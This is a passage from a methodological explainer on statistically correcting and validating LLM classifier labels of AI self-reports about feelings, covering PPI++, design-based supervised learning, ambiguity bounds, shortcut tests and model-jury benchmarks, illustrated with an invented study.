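or 0.0538/400 + 0.1168/10,000, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.4 points. The margin from the 400 human labels alone is 2.9 points. Matching the smaller margin without the classifier would take about 600 human labels.

Errors that cancel out still widen the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the variance in terms of a judge's error rates, and the main term grows with the total share of wrong labels. For a classifier with 50 false affirmations and 50 missed ones, the correction would be zero on average but very uncertain.

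The original method gives the machine labels full weight. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. In the invented study, the best weight for affirmations is about 0.63, because only two-thirds of the classifier's affirmations are real and an extra one is therefore weak evidence of an extra real affirmation in the full set. The table gives approximate 95% margins in percentage points.

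| Label | Classifier's share | Corrected share | Human labels alone | Original correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies | 74% | 70% | ±4.5 | ±2.9 | ±2.8 |
| Hedges | 12.5% | 20% | ±3.9 | ±3.4 | ±3.3 |
| Affirms | 13.5% | 10% | ±2.9 | ±2.4 | ±2.0 |

The correction works even for hedges, half of which the classifier misses. But it fixes only the percentage. The researchers still don't know which of the other 9,600 answers are mislabeled, so the correction doesn't help a team searching for individual reports of distress.

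### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method for studies that go on to run a regression. It replaces each answer's label with an adjusted value:

prediction + (human label − prediction) / (chance of selection).

The second part applies only to answers that people coded. If the prediction is the classifier's label, it is 1 for "affirms" and 0 for anything else. Every answer had a 4% chance of entering the gold set, so each error in that set counts 25 times. A false affirmation gets 1 − 25 = −24, and a missed one gets 0 + 25 = 25. All other answers keep the classifier's label. The values add up to 1,350 − 18 × 25 + 4 × 25 = 1,000, or 10% of the answers.

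A value of −24 is meaningless for a single answer, but the values are right on average, so the researchers can regress them on condition, system and wording. In the full method, a statistical model predicts the human label from the classifier's label and other information, such as the length of the answer. The researchers fit this model on one part of the gold set and apply it to another, so that they never predict an answer's label with a model fitted on that answer.

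Dividing by the chance of selection also lets researchers hand-code a larger share of some kinds of answer than others. If people read every answer labelled "hedges" or "affirms" but only a random 1,200 of the 7,400 labelled as denials, each of those 1,200 counts about six times. This would raise the reported share of hedges from 14% to the correct 20%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

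Egami and colleagues show that results need correcting even when the classifier is accurate. In a simulated regression with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common certain labels were in existing datasets of about 500 texts, using 100 human labels for each. For misinformation, the model's labels were 77.6% accurate, and the uncorrected share was off by 9 points on average. Correction removed the bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9, so using the model's labels with correction did little harm but saved hardly any human work.

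### What the corrections require

Both methods need a gold sample drawn at random, with known chances of selection. Design-based supervised learning allows unequal chances, but every answer must have some chance of selection, so the sample can't be drawn only from classifier disagreements.

The gold answers used for the correction also have to be separate from those used to improve the prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls such reuse "double-dipping" and warns that it makes the corrected intervals too narrow.

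**Each group needs enough human labels.** Suppose the researchers code 200 random answers from each of the two conditions. In the condition with 60% hedges, the original correction has a margin of 4.9 points, wider than the 4.2 points from the human labels alone. Song and colleagues explain that when people have coded only a small share of the answers, machine labels add more noise than information if their variance is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. PPI++ avoids this and reduces the margin to about 3.5 points.

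For the difference between the conditions, the margin of error is 5.9 points with human labels alone and 4.3 with PPI++. That is small enough to detect the false difference of 9.6 points. Detecting a false difference of four points would take roughly 400 gold labels per condition, which would reduce the margin to about three points.

Crayton's attempt at a correction used too few labels to give a precise estimate. With 48 labels per condition, one corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. In the main rater's labels for the same 300 cases in each condition, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

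*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), by Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, also compared the two methods on real data, using regressions on four datasets. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that, both gave more accurate estimates on average than the expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why.

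Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results. Corrections greatly reduced false positives but missed many more real effects than an uncorrected mix of human and machine labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A simple percentage is also easier to estimate than a regression with several coefficients. Still, researchers should publish the estimate from human labels alone next to the corrected one, and explain any large gap between them. Fang and colleagues list free software for both methods, including `ppi_py` for Python and `dsl` for R.

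Both methods treat the human label as correct, so if the coders share a misreading, the correction moves the classifier's percentage towards the one that misreading would produce. Choi and colleagues show how to adjust for known human error rates, provided that the classifier's errors are independent of the coders' errors among items with the same true label. This assumption is doubtful for self-reports, because the same evasive sentences are likely to mislead both the classifier and the coders.

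*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) addresses a more common case, where two coders label every gold answer but an expert reviews only some. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the result to correct the classifier's. In their tests, typical errors were 10–17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative.

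Every gold answer needs a known chance of expert review, even if the coders agree on it. A team that sends only disagreements to a third coder would therefore need to add a random share of the agreements, perhaps one in ten. Chew and Williams also define the true label of a subjective text as the one their review procedure would assign. This definition is sensible for self-reports because it limits the claim to what the answers say under a particular codebook.

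### Bounds for answers with no single right label

Even with a good codebook, some answers have more than one defensible label. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for such cases. The lower end comes from counting every ambiguous answer as a "no", and the upper end from counting every one as a "yes".

If 8% of all answers clearly affirm feeling and another 6% are ambiguous, the share that affirms feeling lies between 8% and 14%. Each end also has sampling error, so if the two figures come from 400 random answers, the range widens to roughly 5% to 17%.

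To avoid having people check every answer for ambiguity, Nakamura and colleagues have several models label the full set and use the models' disagreement to predict which answers are ambiguous. Human coders then judge whether another label would also be defensible for each answer in a random sample, and the researchers use these judgments to correct the predictions with the same kind of formula as in design-based supervised learning. Coders should say yes when in doubt, because wrongly calling a clear answer ambiguous only widens the range, while missing an ambiguous one can make the range too narrow.

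Nakamura and colleagues tried this on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to see which countries present climate change as a security issue. Reviewers found 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. Design-based supervised learning gave much more precise estimates than the bounds did, but only because it assigned every passage one correct label. Choosing different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of an estimated relationship.

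The bounds can be too wide for comparisons between conditions. Suppose two conditions each have 8% clear affirmations and 6% ambiguous answers. The difference between them could be anywhere from −6 to +6 points, but reaching either extreme requires coding every ambiguous answer as "yes" in one condition and "no" in the other, which coders applying a codebook consistently would not do to similar sentences. Researchers can supplement the bounds by relabelling the ambiguous answers under two or three plausible rules and reporting the difference under each.

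| | Correction | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | Every answer has one, and the gold label is it | Only clear answers have one |
| Work for coders | Label a random sample | Label a random sample and mark answers with more than one defensible label |
| Result | One percentage with an interval | A range, with an interval around each end |
| Main danger | Coders consistently misread some answers | Coders overlook ambiguous answers |

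The simplest bounds assume that the classifier labels every clear answer correctly, which is far from true in the invented study. Nakamura and colleagues also give a version that corrects for errors on clear answers, so researchers can combine the two approaches. The corrected 10% is the right figure for how many answers affirm feeling under the study's codebook. If the paper claims more generally that AI systems affirm feeling in about a tenth of their answers, it should also give the range, because another team with an equally reasonable codebook might have reported 8% or 14%.

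## What agreement with human coders leaves unproved

The replacement tests and the corrections both use the coders' labels as the standard, but a classifier can match those labels for a bad reason. Suppose a classifier labels an answer "affirms" whenever the answer contains a first-person emotion phrase, such as "I enjoy", and no "not". On the 400 gold answers, it might find 36 of the 40 affirmations and mislabel 4 other answers as affirmations. Its kappa for "affirms" versus all other labels would be 0.89, well above the 0.74 of the invented study's classifier.

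This shortcut works only because few of the 400 answers are fiction. If researchers asked for diary entries in the next study, the classifier would count almost every cheerful narrator as a system claiming to have feelings, and they could not have predicted this error from the first gold set.

Agreement with human coders does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a label measures the concept it is meant to measure. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl ask whether a measure relates to other observations as the theory predicts. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Borsboom asks whether the thing measured causes the score. Borsboom's version is the easiest to test here, because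 researchers can change the claim in an answer and see whether the label changes too.

### Pita's test on moral language

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with human coders shows only that a model is a reliable coder. The model may have picked up on words that tend to accompany a concept without checking the conditions that define it. Pita cites an experiment on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models relied on words the two sentences shared, and their accuracy fell below 10% when those words pointed to the wrong answer, compared with 50% for guessing. Pita also cites a study in which a model found appeals to authority 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than people after researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

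Pita's remedy is to split the concept into yes-or-no questions. The model answers each one separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a written rule combines the answers. The June paper contains no new data, but Pita's *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) tests the method on AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded language model. AMALIA had to decide whether each of 748 Reddit posts, translated into Portuguese, expressed a moral view about authority. A post counted if it mentioned an authority and either took a stance on obedience or judged the power-holder's conduct. It also counted if it took a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values.

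Pita defines the "recovery gap" as the drop in F1 from a single prompt to the separate questions. A gap of 0.10 or more counts as open and one below 0.05 as closed.

| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, separate questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA (9 billion parameters) | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

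With the single prompt, AMALIA came within six points of much larger models, but the separate questions reproduced only about half of its score. Pita concludes that shortcuts probably account for the rest.

The gap alone doesn't establish that. Half of the posts were positive, yet AMALIA answered yes to "is an authority or the social order present?" for only 18% of them. A model that answers that question badly in isolation would have a large gap even if it read the posts sensibly when given the whole codebook. The gold labels were also uncertain, since annotators disagreed on 317 of the 374 positive posts.

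Pita's error analysis is more direct evidence. AMALIA wrongly found authority in 46 of the test posts that annotators had unanimously labelled negative, and a panel of language-model runs attributed 36 of these errors to surface cues such as general moral outrage. But the runs all used the same model with different prompts, the two initial readings agreed only 63% of the time, and Pita calls the result exploratory. The analysis also doesn't show how AMALIA reached its correct labels.

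As Pita acknowledges, a closed gap shows that a model can apply the concept step by step, but it doesn't prove that the model does so when given a single prompt.

The method is still useful for self-reports because it shows which step fails. A classifier could answer three questions about each response:

1. Is it about the state in the question?
2. Is the system speaking about itself, as itself?
3. Does it assert the state, rather than deny it or leave it open?

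A three-question version of the classifier would assign "affirms" only if all three answers were yes. The invented study's classifier has an F1 of 0.77 for that label. If the three-question version scored 0.40, the researchers could compare its answers to each question with the coders' answers to find where it goes wrong.

### Answers that differ in one respect

Paired answers test for shortcuts without relying on the model's explanation of its own reasoning. Suppose the question is "Do you feel curious when a problem is new?" and the codebook has a fourth label, "off topic", for answers that don't address it. The last three columns show the label each shortcut would produce for each invented answer.

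| Answer | Right label | Any emotion word | Emotion word, unless negated | The phrase "I feel", unless negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel curious." | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms |
| "A character I write feels curious." | Off topic | Affirms | Affirms | Off topic |
| "Users say I seem curious." | Off topic | Affirms | Affirms | Off topic |
| "I do not feel curious." | Denies | Affirms | Denies | Denies |
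| "Yes, every time." | Affirms | Off topic | Off topic | Off topic |
| "I feel the question is badly put." | Off topic | Off topic | Off topic | Affirms |

If a classifier labels all of the first four rows "affirms", it is reacting to the word "curious" regardless of who is curious. If it changes only the fourth label to "denies", it detects negation but still doesn't distinguish whose state is being described. A classifier that only looks for the phrase "I feel" would label all four rows correctly, so researchers also need the last two answers to expose that shortcut. One of them makes the claim without the usual words, and the other contains those words but doesn't make the claim.

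Real answers are longer, so a better test would start with 50 real affirmations from outside the gold set and rewrite each one in these ways, changing as little else as possible. A classifier that relies on a shortcut would mislabel the same version of nearly every affirmation, while scattered errors would fall on different versions. If the classifier labels none of the 50 "character" versions "affirms", its true error rate on such answers is probably below 6%. The test can detect only the shortcuts that the rewrites were designed to reveal.

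People should check the rewritten answers, even though a model could do it faster. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three models choose the more acceptable sentence in each of 348 English pairs. The models matched the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs where most people had not supported the intended answer, compared with 47% for a single human judge. There were only 19 such pairs, so these percentages are rough.

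Researchers can also change the codebook while keeping the same answers. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, warn that a model may apply the everyday meaning of a label instead of the written definition. One dataset of protests includes rallies in support of a person, while another coding scheme excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning would label these rallies the same way under both definitions. To test for this, researchers could reverse the rule that a general caveat does not make an answer a hedge. The label for "Yes, I enjoy it, though my training may be why I say so" should then change from "affirms" to "hedges".

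### When people share the mistake

Human coders can use shortcuts too, and a classifier that uses the same ones will agree with them. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other but only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. The researchers discovered this only because they knew what the daters did afterwards. They would have no such outcome to check how coders interpret an AI self-report like "something in me may work the way interest works in you".

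Human coders and a classifier can agree because they follow the same flawed codebook. Suppose the codebook defines "affirms" as "the system uses an emotion word about itself". Two coders and a classifier could apply this rule almost perfectly and all count "I'm happy to help" as a report of happiness. Their agreement would be excellent, but the published percentage of "affirms" codes would mostly measure politeness. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a study of ratings predicted from survey comments, makes the general point that coders can agree consistently on the wrong thing.

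Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that people and models have difficulty with the same texts, and they take this as some evidence that the models' labels are valid. The inference seems reasonable, since a crude keyword rule would probably have difficulty with different texts. But they also note that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat and usually a poor measure of the concept. Forcing every unclear text into one category can also raise agreement while reducing validity. A team that keeps revising its codebook until the coders agree could therefore make its labels less valid.

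One inexpensive check is to show 50 answers labelled "affirms" to people who have never seen the codebook and ask them to write down what, if anything, the system claims about itself. If many of them write that it claims nothing and is only being polite, the codebook needs to change, even if kappa is high.

### Reconstructing a passage from its label

In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) proposes a test that needs no human labels. It assumes that a valid label should help a model write something like the original text.

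1. The model labels a passage, for example as "negative".
2. It writes many new passages with that label, following a description of the original's subject, style and length.
3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, measures how similar the new passages are to the original.
4. The label fails if the original is less similar to them than a passage written from that label would normally be.

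The test counts only if the model assigns the intended label to at least 90% of its own new passages, and if passages written from different labels clearly differ from one another.

Hansen tried this on financial texts. All five sample passages passed when the labels were positive, neutral and negative. On a five-step scale, two passages labelled "mostly negative" failed, because only 5% to 7% of the new passages written for that label received it when classified. Three of the five passages failed when the labels were for whether a passage was clear or vague. On a larger set of news sentences, where human annotators had fully agreed, 82% of the model's labels passed the test and 92% matched the human labels. Where annotators had not fully agreed, 68% passed and 65% matched.

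Tiny differences can decide a result. For one bank filing, the similarity score was 0.623 and the cut-off was 0.620. Passages written to be negative still had a similarity of 0.577 to passages written to be positive, presumably because they shared a subject and style.

The second condition also seems too easy to meet. As Hansen describes the procedure, the cut-off comes from repeated draws of the same similarity score that is being tested, so the check should pass about 95% of the time even if passages written from two labels are indistinguishable. All 30 checks passed in the sentiment experiments with the main model, including "negative" against "mostly negative" for a news article, where the model could hardly ever recognise its own "mostly negative" passages.

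Self-reports would make this worse, because their labels often depend on the word "not". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that embeddings of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" are very similar, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embeddings failed a simple test of negation. "I feel curious" and "I do not feel curious" would probably have similar embeddings too. Hansen also points out that a model may refuse to write some kinds of text that it can recognise. A model trained to deny having feelings might write poor examples of text that affirms them, and correct labels would then fail.

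The most serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong about where one label ends and another begins. Suppose it classifies "I can't tell whether I feel anything" as a denial. Asked for denials, it will write sentences like that one, label them "denies" and rate them as similar to the original, so none of these steps will reveal the mistake.

Hansen's first condition is still useful as a test in which researchers ask the classifier to write 100 hedged answers and count how many it then labels "hedges". When Hansen left "clear" and "vague" undefined, the model gave the intended label to only 65% of the passages it wrote for the bank filing, and adding definitions solved the problem. The check takes minutes and could reveal a badly defined label before anyone pays coders.

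### Labels from a jury of models

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduces ContentBench, which uses models to produce the reference labels. Two models wrote short posts about academic research. Those two and a third then sorted the posts into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and descriptions of procedure. Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label, then checked the remaining 1,000 posts and their labels by hand. The best of 59 cheaper models matched these labels 97% to 99.8% of the time, for a few dollars per 50,000 posts.

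Haman describes this as agreement with a documented procedure on clearly classifiable posts, not proof that models equal trained coders. For self-reports, keeping only the clear cases would remove much of what researchers need to test. Suppose three models agree on 95% of plain denials and affirmations but only half of the hedges. If hedges make up 20% of the answers, keeping only the answers the models agree on would remove the hardest hedges and reduce the share of hedges to about 12%.

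The filter also inflates the scores of the models being tested. Tang and Qu found that using a model to remove doubtful sentence pairs raised ten other models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. The filter had removed many pairs that people found acceptable but models got wrong.

Unanimity among three models is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only

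9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges.

By the same formula, three model judges would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that divided people, so a jury of models would probably do better on plain denials.

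ContentBench is more useful for finding shortcuts than for deciding whether to replace coders. Its sarcastic posts use words of praise to criticise, much as "a character I write feels curious" uses an emotion word without claiming the emotion. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of each label, the 59 models recognised on average 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of every other kind. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, matched 76% of the labels in that half but only 4% in a separate set of 500 difficult sarcastic posts. A similar collection of self-reports, with many disclaimers, fiction and polite phrases, would help researchers rule out bad classifiers cheaply and notice when a company's update has changed a good one.

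Agreement in Haman's check would not show how people read the answers, because the check started from labels that the models had already chosen. Schroeder and colleagues found that people who see a model's label tend to accept it. Two people could produce a gold set by labeling the 1,000 posts blind, which would take each of them about 17 hours at a minute per post.
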